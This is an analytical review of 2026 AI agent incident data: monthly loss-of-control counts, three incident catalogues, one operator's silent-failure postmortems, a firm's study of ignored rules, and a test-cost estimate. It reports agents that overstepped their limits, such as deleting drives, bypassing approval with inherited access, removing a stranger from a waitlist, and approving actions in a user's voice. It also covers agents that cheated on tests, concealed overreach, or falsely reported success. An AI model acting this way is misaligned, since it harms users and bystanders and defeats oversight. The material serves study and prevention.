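The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported in late August that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The Guardian had received the findings first. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives a figure of 306 for July, an increase of 93.67%. Daily News is a minor website and a weak source, but its numbers are consistent with each other, since an increase of 93.67% to 306 implies 158 incidents in June.

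The table shows these figures beside the study's. The daily rates and the count for the middle period are calculated from the published totals.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July may well have the highest count of any calendar month, but its daily rate only equals that of February and March, and the rate in June was about half as high. A single line rising from October to July would therefore misrepresent the series. Agents may have misbehaved less in June, people may have posted less, or the Observatory may have changed its method, and it's impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

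The total doesn't show how many incidents were recorded between March and June, because sources differ on the period it covers. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 alone, while Daily News gives 1,664 as everything the Observatory had tracked by August. The Daily News description would mean that far fewer incidents were recorded in spring than in late winter, while Eastern Eye's would put the spring count higher.

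Public attention probably contributed to July's count. News of the Hugging Face breach came out on 16 July, so people on X had good reason to look for misbehaving agents and post what they found. The March study had also made news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* lists articles about it from 27 and 28 March, many of them Greek or Indian. If that coverage encouraged more posting, the effect had apparently worn off by June. Daily figures for July would be a simple test, because news of the breach can't explain any increase before 16 July.

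Common Dreams reports that the researchers want governments to track AI misbehaviour the way they track disease outbreaks. Epidemiologists who count infections also want to know how many people took a test. The nearest equivalent here is the number of posts that passed pre-screening, and readers need that number for the same month to interpret a monthly count.

Software developers still post most of the later incidents, and most still do no serious harm, according to Dalmacija Danas. Știrile ProTV describes other cases like the deployment that Claude approved in its user's voice, in which AI systems copied their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. An investigator who finds an approval in a log should therefore check which account or program sent it, as well as whether it sounds like the user.

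In one case, an OpenClaw agent trying to get its user into a morning class at an Australian gym removed another member from the waiting list without the user's knowledge. It later apologised but couldn't put that person back. The user could post about this because he had the agent's messages. The other member may have known only that their name was no longer on the list.

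## Three catalogues built from other people's reports

The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list may not know that an agent was involved, but the case appears to be Incident 1642 in the AI Incident Database. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used that entry as an example in a study of how agents fail people. Such catalogues let anyone look through hundreds of failures at once. But their compilers mostly work from news articles, company reports and security advisories, so a catalogue can't include facts that no source mentioned.

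Three catalogues from 2026 focus on agents. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from public disclosures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention.

| | Agent Incident Registry | Wang and colleagues | METR |
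|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 487, up to 5 September 2026 | 695, mainly from a snapshot of 17 June 2026 | 44, as of June 2026 |
| What qualifies | An agent acted, came under attack, misled someone or took part in a security test | An agent in real use failed a person who used or encountered it | An agent took steps clearly against its user's intention |
| Main sources | Security disclosures, incident databases, press | Press reports behind the two repositories | METR's own tests and AI companies' reports |
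| What the compilers coded | Whether harm happened, how the event came to light, who acted and how | 12 failure modes, at low or high autonomy | Degree of overreach and of deception |
| What is mostly missing | Tool access, safeguards, cost | What the user could see, stop or undo | The size of any harm, and whatever companies missed or kept private |

The three catalogues have 1,226 entries in total, but they cover fewer agent incidents than that. Kumar and colleagues also searched incident databases, so some events are probably in more than one catalogue, and many of their records describe a flaw that never hurt anyone.

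### How an event becomes an entry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find candidates that described the same event, they compared identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Such a check might stop someone from entering PocketOS and "Rabbit OS" as two incidents.

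The compilers included a record only if they could open a web page for it and copy a sentence from that page word for word. They set aside 52 leads that had no such page. They rate 457 records as high-confidence and the other 30, which depend on second-hand reports, as medium. They point out that a quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the website that hosts the collection, calls it "verified", which is accurate only in that narrow sense.

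Anyone can propose an incident on the website by sending a link to a primary source, a sentence about what the agent did and an address for replies. But a freelancer who told nobody that their agent had deleted a client's files has no link to send. To get the incident into the registry, the freelancer would first have to publish an account, which embarrassed operators and people in legal disputes want to avoid.

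Each record counts once, whether it describes one person's lost folder or a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

The two repositories that Wang and colleagues used are older and much broader. In June 2026, AIAAIC had 2,249 entries and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. Their entries summarise publicly reported cases and link to the source articles. Heavy press coverage of a case doesn't by itself increase the number of incidents. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page has 34 reports under a single incident, a spying campaign in which Anthropic believes a Chinese state-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent.

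The editors' interests affect what gets in. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July. A large cluster concerns Kosovo, because he had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Only 11 of the 148 are in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those are about human criminals using AI. Incident numbers don't follow the order of events. The loss of PocketOS's database in April is Incident 1469, while the case of the OpenClaw agent that went through a Meta director's inbox in February is Incident 1542.

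Wang and colleagues searched the 3,754 entries in the two repositories for agents in three ways. They collected incidents involving any of 98 agent products they had listed, took every entry tagged "agentic", and looked for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. This produced 979 entries, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They then read the linked reports and rejected 255 entries. In 135 of these the subject wasn't an agent, in 52 the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure didn't arise between the agent and a person.

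They also checked what the search had missed, which few compilers do. Of 280 randomly chosen entries that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, and none of these needed a new category. At that rate the search missed about 230 qualifying incidents (the sample is consistent with roughly 150 to 330), or around a quarter of the total. The list of categories may well be fairly complete for what the repositories contain, even though the collection of cases isn't.

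The repositories overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both, an overlap of 20%. They conclude that neither repository would have been enough alone. That conclusion seems right, but the 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. If the same overlap held across all 979 search results, about 160 incidents would have appeared twice, but they removed only 29 duplicates.

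The two repositories may share more of the recent, well-publicised agent failures than of the older cases. If not, some events may be in the 695 twice, under titles too different to match. For example, AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion is "AI coding assistant deletes company database", which names neither the product nor the company.

The gym incident, Incident 1642, can't have been in a snapshot from 17 June, because the AI Incident Database had assigned numbers only up to 1618 by the end of July. Wang and colleagues presumably added at least one case later.

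### Why 24% is not a risk

Kumar and colleagues mark a record as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, so they class the Copilot attack as demonstrated capability. They record separately how each event came to light, because that doesn't determine whether anyone was harmed. Eighteen of the 110 attacks and attempts observed in the wild did no harm. They count one research demonstration as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented.

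The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system (one that produces text, code or images) took the action itself. It leaves out driverless vehicles, agents that were only the target of an attack, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's answer. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. That is the share of these records, and it may not be the share of all agent failures that hurt somebody.

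The table below shows why that would be a mistake. The figures for the 336 records come from adding up the finer breakdown that Kumar and colleagues publish.

| How the event came to light | Harmful, out of all 487 | Harmful, out of the 336 |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an attack, misuse or an attempt | 92 of 110 | 44 of 56 |
| Safety failure: no adversary provoked it | 87 of 92 | 34 of 38 |
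| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 2 of 199 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 | 1 of 78 |
| Total | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

In the first two rows, 78 of the 94 records in the main analysis involve harm, or 83%. In the next two, 3 of 242 do, or about 1%. The overall share is a mixture of the two:

share with harm = 83% × f + 1% × (1 − f)

where f is the fraction of records in the first two rows. In the registry f is 28%, which gives 24%. Suppose that researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with the same 1% of them harmful. The share would fall to about 15%, although the number of harmful records would have risen slightly, from 81 to 84. The 83% isn't a risk either. An agent's harmless slip seldom makes the news, so most of the failures that people report from ordinary use are ones that hurt someone.

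The share of records that involve realised harm also depends on individual publishers. The largest source, the independent security research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involves realised harm, so removing the site raises the share from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources removes half of the records and raises the share to 40%. The usual statistical margin for 81 out of 336 is 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. Kumar and colleagues also resampled the data by website, which widened the range to 15% to 38%. Even that range covers only uncertainty within the registry, since nobody knows how many times people ran these agents.

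### Twelve ways for an agent to fail someone

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. Two of them began with 200 incidents chosen at random, wrote a short description of each breakdown, and grouped similar descriptions. They then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded incidents as low autonomy if the person took part in each of the agent's contributions, or high autonomy if the agent took the lead and the person only occasionally approved or checked its work. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. An incident can have more than one failure mode, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

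| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear role: people don't know that it is an AI, or whom it speaks for | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Limited visibility: users can't see what it is doing or has done | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
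| Boundary violation: it does more than the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices before the error has an effect | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention: users see the problem too late to prevent it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
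| Behavioural drift: it moves away from its role over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Overextended authority: it uses old permissions for new purposes | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Dependency: people rely on it too much | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The low-autonomy column includes many chatbots, and a chatbot that invents newspaper articles hasn't acted through any tool. A reader who wants to know how agents misuse files, accounts and payments should probably start with the 242 high-autonomy incidents, though even those include the 2016 death of a Tesla driver who had relied on Autopilot for months.

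Every failure mode occurs at both low and high autonomy, and Wang and colleagues find that greater autonomy changes the form a failure takes more often than its category. Failures that nobody could repair are one example. At low autonomy, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false claim returned three days after the company corrected it. At high autonomy, Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, so the files could not be recovered.

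All 12 modes occur at both levels partly because of how Wang and colleagues built the list. They derived the categories from a collection in which two thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy, which, as they acknowledge, favoured categories that suit agents less well. The incidents also span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy ones occurred near the end, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing old products with new ones.

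Some of the largest differences in the table follow from the definitions. For example, 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" are at high autonomy, because a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object before the next one.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The registry seems at first to offer a clear answer. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. (Kumar and colleagues code the freedom that the agent exercised in the event, whatever the product's marketing promised. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several destructive commands without approval, but within a task its user had given it.)

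But the records in these groups came to light in very different ways. Attacks in the wild and safety failures make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents but only two of the 25 on agents that need approval. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every group had the full catalogue's mix of disclosure classes, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order, and most of the pattern disappeared. The first two figures depend on a handful of records, so the registry can't be used to determine whether autonomy is harmless.

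Wang and colleagues make a different argument, that the danger depends on the configuration, meaning how much the agent does before a person is next involved and whether anyone can undo it. They expect the same model, given the same task, to fail differently under different configurations. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen, but he would have got a list if it had only been able to report what it found.

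This is persuasive about the eggs, and it should hold for many purchases and deletions. But the 695 incidents don't include cases in which the same model did the same task under two configurations, so the general claim is still a hypothesis.

Their best case concerns an approval step that should have prevented a failure. In December 2025 Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. A catalogue with a field for "Was approval required?" would have recorded "yes" here, and readers would have overestimated the protection.

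### METR's scales for overreach and deception

METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to conceal this or avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard a human would have found it to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

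Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. This is reassuring about the incidents on the list but is much weaker evidence about incidents in general, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

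Neither scale measures harm. An agent that cheats on a test and hides it can score on both scales without harming anyone. The Antigravity agent's user lost years of photographs and client work, but the incident probably wouldn't qualify for METR's list, since nothing suggests that the agent knew it was deleting the wrong files. The deletion would be a safety failure with realised harm under Kumar and colleagues' definitions. METR's highest scores are therefore a poor starting point for finding the most damaging failures.

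The sources also make the list uneven. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and picked the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, supplied 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. The last two incidents came from one or two companies that shared them anonymously.

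Nearly half of the list therefore comes from Anthropic's own publications. The company deserves credit for its openness, but the list can't be used to rank its models against others. METR also uses Claude Opus 4.7 as a grader, which is awkward because seven of the incidents come from that model's system card. METR publishes its rubric and the individual scores, so someone could have a different company's model grade the incidents again and compare the scores.

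Access to companies' material matters most for judging whether an agent acted "knowingly". People who find their files gone can't tell whether the agent knew it was exceeding its task. The best evidence is what the agent wrote before it acted. METR has full transcripts of its own tests but only short descriptions of many public incidents, and it warns that this makes those incidents harder to grade and interpret.

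Anthropic's inquiry into the test runs in which its models broke into outside organisations illustrates what such material can add. Anthropic reports that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The organisations could have found the intrusion in their own records, but they had no way to learn how Claude had treated this evidence. The finding leaves open which fault of context was at work, because Claude may have failed to use the evidence or formed a false belief about it. Anthropic has since made an extendable eight-week agreement with METR, whereas the outside researchers at OpenAI had six days for the Hugging Face case.

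### What the sources left out

Kumar and colleagues had planned to record which tools each agent could reach, but they couldn't establish this for any of the 487 records. Too few sources mention a sum of money, whether the action was reversible, or how much authority the agent had, so Kumar and colleagues left these fields out of their analysis. For 390 records, the source doesn't say what the safeguards did. The registry can therefore show whether a safeguard "existed and held" for at most 97 incidents, although Enkrypt AI's website presents it as a record of this.

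When a record doesn't mention safeguards, Kumar and colleagues code them as "unknown", which is the right choice. Coding them as "no safeguard" would make it appear that at least 80% of these agents had no protection. The remaining 97 records are not a fair sample, because people seldom write about a safeguard that worked.

Wang and colleagues name five things that neither of their two repositories records:

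- the level of autonomy at which the agent was running
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm.

They coded autonomy themselves from the linked articles, but only as low or high, because few articles gave enough detail for a finer scale. An agent counts as highly autonomous whether its user approved a plan beforehand or saw only a summary afterwards, although the first user had a chance to prevent the failure.

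A witness could easily fill most of these blanks. An operator normally knows what the agent could access, whether it had to ask permission and how long the repair took, and would be able to get the number of actions since the last instruction from the log. The AI Incident Database's entry on Operator's purchase of eggs lists OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer. It gives the exact cost, $31.43, because the journalist who wrote about the purchase had also paid for it.

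Compilers who rely on articles can also repeat a claim that later proved wrong. Wang and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of an agent destroying what a recovery depends on, and describe the backups as deleted along with the database, but Railway restored the data two days later. The two repositories differ on what happened to the Meta director's emails. AIAAIC states in its title that the agent deleted them, while the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly tried" in its own. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200.

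Someone compiling a catalogue could settle some of this by writing to the people involved. The registry contains 92 safety failures, and many of the sources must name someone who was there. The message could ask what the agent had access to, what was supposed to stop it, how long the recovery took and what it cost. If a third of the people answered, the registry could record the agent's tool access for about 30 failures, compared with none now. The replies would not be a random sample, since an operator who had ignored a warning might prefer not to answer.

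### Who did the coding

One curator made or settled the registry's original labels. A second person then reviewed all 487 records, but could see those labels. This kind of review is good at catching slips, but it is a poor test of whether someone starting from the sources would choose the same labels, because people tend to accept a plausible label that is already in place. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and report no figure for agreement.

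They do show how much one doubtful judgement could affect their results. In 113 records, it's debatable whether the agent acted or whether, for example, a person acted on its output. Of all the records in which they decided that the agent had acted, 33% involve realised harm. Deciding the doubtful cases differently could bring that figure as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

Wang and colleagues did test agreement, by having two of them separately code 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. Their kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 (behavioural drift) to 0.93 (unclear role) for the failure modes. These figures are high, but the two had spent sixteen rounds working out the definitions together, and a newcomer with only the codebook would probably agree with them less often. They then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so only one person coded each.

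Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which they call a conflict of interest that bears on what they collected for the registry and how they coded it. Their paper lists them at the software company Anaconda, while the registry's website carries Enkrypt AI's copyright and classifies records under Enkrypt AI's risk scheme. They plan a corrections process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they closed the dataset in September.

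A company that sells protection against attackers benefits if attacks look common and damaging. The paper doesn't seem written to make them look that way. It warns against using the registry for risk scores or vendor rankings, and it draws attention to failures that no attacker caused. The conflict of interest could still have influenced less visible decisions, such as where to search and which candidates counted as agents. Outsiders could check some of these decisions, because the authors have kept a file showing which candidates they merged and why.

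### Turning records into tests

Testers can use a catalogue to find what they have forgotten to test, but not to estimate how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues compared the 12 kinds of system in the registry with the cases in InjecAgent, the benchmark in which all 1,054 cases contain an attacker's hidden instruction. By their mapping, 434 cases resemble attacks on an office assistant, 434 on a browser agent and 186 on a coding agent. They found none for the other nine kinds, which include agents with a long-term memory and groups of agents working together.

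The number of kinds of system covered depends on the mapping. InjecAgent runs every case in one generic test program, so a literal reading would give one kind instead of three. Failures without an adversary are absent under any mapping, and this gap matters more because the registry has 92 such failures.

InjecAgent was designed to study attacks, so the gap is not a flaw in it. Other benchmarks are broader but leave the same gap. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks as well as 629 security cases, and it checks the state of the system afterwards, but its security cases all involve an artificial attacker. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so it doesn't cover harm that follows from a harmless request, such as one to clear a cache.

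A tester could build a missing case from the Antigravity deletion. The agent would get a copy of a drive with several projects and a request to clear one project's cache. In half of the runs it could delete anything on the drive, and in the other half only files inside that project. In half of each group, deleted files would go to a recycle bin. The tester would then check whether the agent had deleted anything outside the project and whether it had told the user.

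Running each of the four combinations 100 times would give a failure rate with a known denominator, which no catalogue can provide. It would also test Wang and colleagues' claim about configurations, because the model and the task would stay the same throughout. They propose this kind of experiment, and would also ask whether the user could have seen, stopped or undone the failure, and who else it affected.

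Even if the agent deleted nothing it shouldn't have in 100 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. At 100,000 such requests a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 wrong deletions. Finding rare failures takes either a great many runs or runs that start from conditions close to those that caused a real failure.

The catalogues are weakest at supplying those conditions. A record may say that an agent wiped a drive while clearing a cache, but the tester also needs the wording of the request, the folder names, the approval settings and what the agent had been doing beforehand. The user may still have all of these details, but a tester without them has to guess, and could easily build a test too simple to reproduce the failure.

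Kumar and colleagues caution that the number of records is also a poor guide to which tests to build first. A failure may have ten records because it happened to people who like to publish. A tester could give some priority to failures whose victims are least able to report them. For the gym case, the tester could build an imitation booking system with other members on the waiting list, ask an agent to get its user into the class, and then check that everyone else still had their place.

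## Twenty-two postmortems from one running system

The owner of an agent system can record details that catalogues lack, such as the settings, the logs and what happened the week before. In June 2026, Wei Wu, an independent researcher who designed, owns and operates such a system, published a study of 22 postmortems from it. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), published that October, Wu then tried to detect some of the same failures automatically.

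The system is a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. It has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect material, summarise it and send digests to the user. It also answers messages and keeps a store of notes. The 22 incidents come from eight weeks of operation.

### Failures that looked like success

Wu studied silent failures, in which something breaks but no error reaches a person in a form they can act on. An incident qualified for the study if the system's own indicators had stayed green for some time after the fault began. Each postmortem traces the chain of causes, and Wu required a diagram of that chain before anyone attempted a fix. Nearly all the postmortems identify a trigger, a design flaw that spread the fault, and something that hid it.

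Users easily notice a crash, but they have no reason to look further when a scheduled digest arrives on time and reads well. Wu calls the worst cases "fail-plausible" because a language model turns the error itself into believable text.

Agents also report false successes in benchmarks. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for cases where the agent claimed to have finished a task but the system's records showed it had not. These false claims occurred in 45–48% of failed runs in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the customer could also take actions. The rate seems to depend heavily on the setting, so the frequencies in Wu's system may not apply elsewhere.

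### From a bad character to a false crisis

One of the 22 incidents began with a nightly job that looked for themes across about 290 notes.

1. Some text collected from the web contained a malformed character, which made a program stop partway through writing a request to a language model.
2. The service received an incomplete request and returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The program printed this error on the channel it used for results. The next program stored it as if it were a finding from the notes.
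4. A second language model, asked to connect the findings, received a batch of these error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and a person reading it realised that something was wrong.

No such crisis existed. (The Hugging Face breach described earlier happened in July, after Wu published the study.) The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate channel.

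Someone who had only the digest would probably have reported, correctly, that the model made up a story. That would lead to a remedy such as telling the model not to invent facts, but the model would still have received the next batch of error messages as findings.

### Kinds of failure and time to detection

Wu sorts the incidents by mechanism. The figure of ten in the table comes from subtracting the two stated counts from 22.

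| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the platform | Ten in the first three rows together | Code works in development but fails on the live machine |
| Mistaken design assumptions | | A program reads a model's answer by line number, and the model leaves out a line |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | | An exhausted free quota reaches the user as "502: Bad Gateway" |
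| Errors turned into plausible content | 4 | The false crisis |
| Steps nobody carried out, and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never runs because nobody scheduled it |

The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, with a median of several days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note about a completed task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The underlying software reserves that file for its own use, and any text in it changes how the agent replies. Every reply then consisted of a code that the software removed, so the user received nothing for 13 hours. The agent apparently had no information about the file name's special meaning, which makes this a case of missing context.

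The 60-day failure affected a backup to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format and its file permissions, before the operating system's audit log showed that a security setting was blocking access. The same setting had blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal during the investigation.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent them. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks caught almost none, but this is partly by definition, since a fault that a test catches at once never becomes a silent failure.

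The study could include only failures that someone had noticed, so the true range of times is wider. On 28 September, Wu found that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months while reporting success. This failure therefore probably began while Wu was still collecting the original 22. The jobs saved 327 empty notes, some of which fed into the weekly review and the nightly summary. Wu found the problem only because a count that should have been positive came out as zero during an unrelated check.

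### Turning a postmortem into a check

Wu describes three stages in learning from a failure. Someone repairs the fault, writes a general rule against that kind of fault, and then writes a program that searches the whole system for violations. By June there were 23 rules and 14 such programs. A general version of the software, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, lets other operators supply their own rules. For example, it can compare the list of jobs that should run with those scheduled, which would catch the daily job in the table.

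The false crisis led to a check that searches finished digests for error codes and similar technical text. To test the check, Wu runs it on the original false digest, which it must flag. Wu then disables the check and repeats the test, and this time the digest must get through. The second run matters because a check can pass for the wrong reason. Wu once found 67 checks that had been running an empty line of code for months and reporting no problems.

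This check is one of five that Wu combined into a program that reads digests. The program flagged all six known bad examples and none of four good ones. It missed all four examples of new kinds of failure, including one in which the model had paraphrased the errors instead of copying them. It also could not detect 16 of the 24 incidents in the expanded collection, because they left nothing wrong in the text sent to the user.

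The evidence that faults recurred less often is suggestive but thin. Wu reports no recurrence of any fault after a program had begun searching for it, while every fault that did recur had only been repaired. In one case, two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, the same fault returned in eight scripts. But the follow-up was short, and nobody knows how often the faults would have returned without the programs. If each of the 14 kinds of fault would have come back once a year on average, and Wu watched for four weeks after writing each program, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing no repeats even if the programs did nothing.

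Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, and that the checks added afterwards would largely block 13 from recurring. The figure of 13 is a prediction, not a count of failures prevented.

Wu reports that new silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate during the study, but elsewhere says that incidents became less frequent in the later weeks. The two statements are hard to reconcile without weekly counts. The October follow-up doesn't settle the question either. Once its alarms could affect the system's scores and alert a person, the digest reader ran for 12 days without raising any. Wu had committed beforehand to reporting such a result as an absence of evidence, and did so. The programs may have prevented failures, or the digest reader may have missed them.

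### One author and an AI co-writer

Wu built the system, decided what had caused each failure and judged whether the repairs worked. Anthropic's Claude helped write the postmortems and drafted the October paper under Wu's supervision. No independent reviewer classified the incidents, which is a weakness because Wu had already seen that Claude tended to jump from a symptom to a plausible fix.

Wu answers that the labels have practical consequences, since a wrong label makes an automatic test fail. Such a test can show that a check recognises the false digest, but not that Wu has correctly explained how the digest came about. A better test would be to give an outside engineer the raw logs from five incidents, without the postmortems, and compare the causes the engineer finds with Wu's. Wu has published the postmortems, so outsiders can at least look for gaps in them.

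The digest reader had silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact digest and reported that the digest was cut off. The first draft of the paper listed eight of these failures, and a comparison with the system's change records turned up two more. Wu deserves credit for the correction, but it also shows how easily the people who run a system can undercount its faults.

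A series still has advantages over isolated reports. The machine, the operator and most of the software stay the same, so a reader can see whether a repair held. The operator can also keep investigating after the first explanation fails. Someone reporting on the backup in its second week might have blamed the drive's format, and that explanation would have stayed in a catalogue. An operator who knows how many jobs ran can also supply the denominator for a failure rate. If each of the 40 jobs ran daily, there were about 2,240 runs in eight weeks. But one incident can affect 60 runs or none, so calculating the rate would require a count of the affected runs, not just the 22 incidents.

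Full logs are another advantage, although Wu had to reconstruct two early incidents afterwards. The postmortems also vary in quality with how long the logs survived.

### When the rule was already loaded

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (Takase Studios, 2026) draws on five months of the company's own records. Takase Studios is a two-person Japanese calligraphy firm that uses about a dozen agent roles for work such as website engineering and customer relations. Each agent loads written rules and reference documents at the start of a session. The firm usually added a rule after a mistake.

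It then had AI models search some 4,000 recorded conversations for failures that someone or something had caught. The models first read the conversations that contained words typical of corrections, then read the rest to check whether selecting by keyword had distorted the result.

| Where the relevant rule was | Keyword group (795 failures) | All others (1,118 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Not loaded | 0.6% | 2.8% |
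| Loaded without the background that shows when it applies | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Fully loaded but not recognised as relevant | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Recognised but not followed | 12.1% | 12.7% |

The last two rows cover unused context and make up over 90% of the failures in both groups. If this is right, another rule would have addressed very few of them.

The finer distinctions are poorly supported. On review, the evidence quoted for a label fully supported it in only 44% of cases, and a second search supported only the broad conclusion that more knowledge would not have prevented most of the failures. The result also depends on counting the rules an agent had and not the facts it lacked. Suppose an agent cites a file that doesn't exist, and its instructions include "verify paths before citing them". This counts as unused context because the rule was loaded, but the agent also lacked the correct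 path. As a firm adds general rules, more of its failures will fall under one of them.

The firm also counted 19 cases in which its agents redid work that was already settled. A person caught 14 and automatic blocks caught five, while the written rules caught none. Takase Studios later added a correction, because a rule that works prevents the failure, so its successes could never appear in this count.

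Evidence apart from that comparison supports automatic blocks. The web-reading tool invented the contents of PDF files. A written warning about this failed three times, but blocking the tool from opening PDFs ended the problem. Blocks can raise false alarms, though, and only about one in eight alarms from another of the firm's blocks was genuine.

The firm also replayed old failures with and without the relevant rule. In its first report, the strongest model repeated the mistake in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. But Takase Studios' *A Rule at the Top of the Prompt* (2026) reports no significant change in how often replies repeated the original session's exact mistake, so the earlier drop is weak evidence that a written rule prevents repeats.

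### Sixty dollars out of $180

Unlike Wu and Takase Studios, Meiklejohn concentrates on money in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*. He separates the part of a bill he can tie directly to failures from the part he can't. He builds Zabriskie, a social app for fans of live music, almost entirely with AI agents. One night in June 2026, he was trying to merge about a dozen changes, but the automated tests kept failing for reasons unrelated to those changes. Agents had written the tests in separate sessions and reused the same invented users, so data added for one test broke another.

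The tests ran on rented machines and used about $180 of a $200 allowance. Failed and cancelled runs took 3,903 of the 11,722 minutes of machine time, so their share of the bill is

$180 × 3,903 / 11,722 ≈ $60

Meiklejohn considers this figure too low, because many successful runs were only needed after an earlier failure. He attributes most of the $180 to the bad test design. A rough calculation supports him. The 168 runs cost an average of $1.07 each, so if 12 changes had needed three runs apiece, the bill would have been about $39 and the avoidable part about $141. Three runs per change is a guess, but anyone with the run history can check the $60. A cost estimate should give both figures and explain the assumption behind the larger one.

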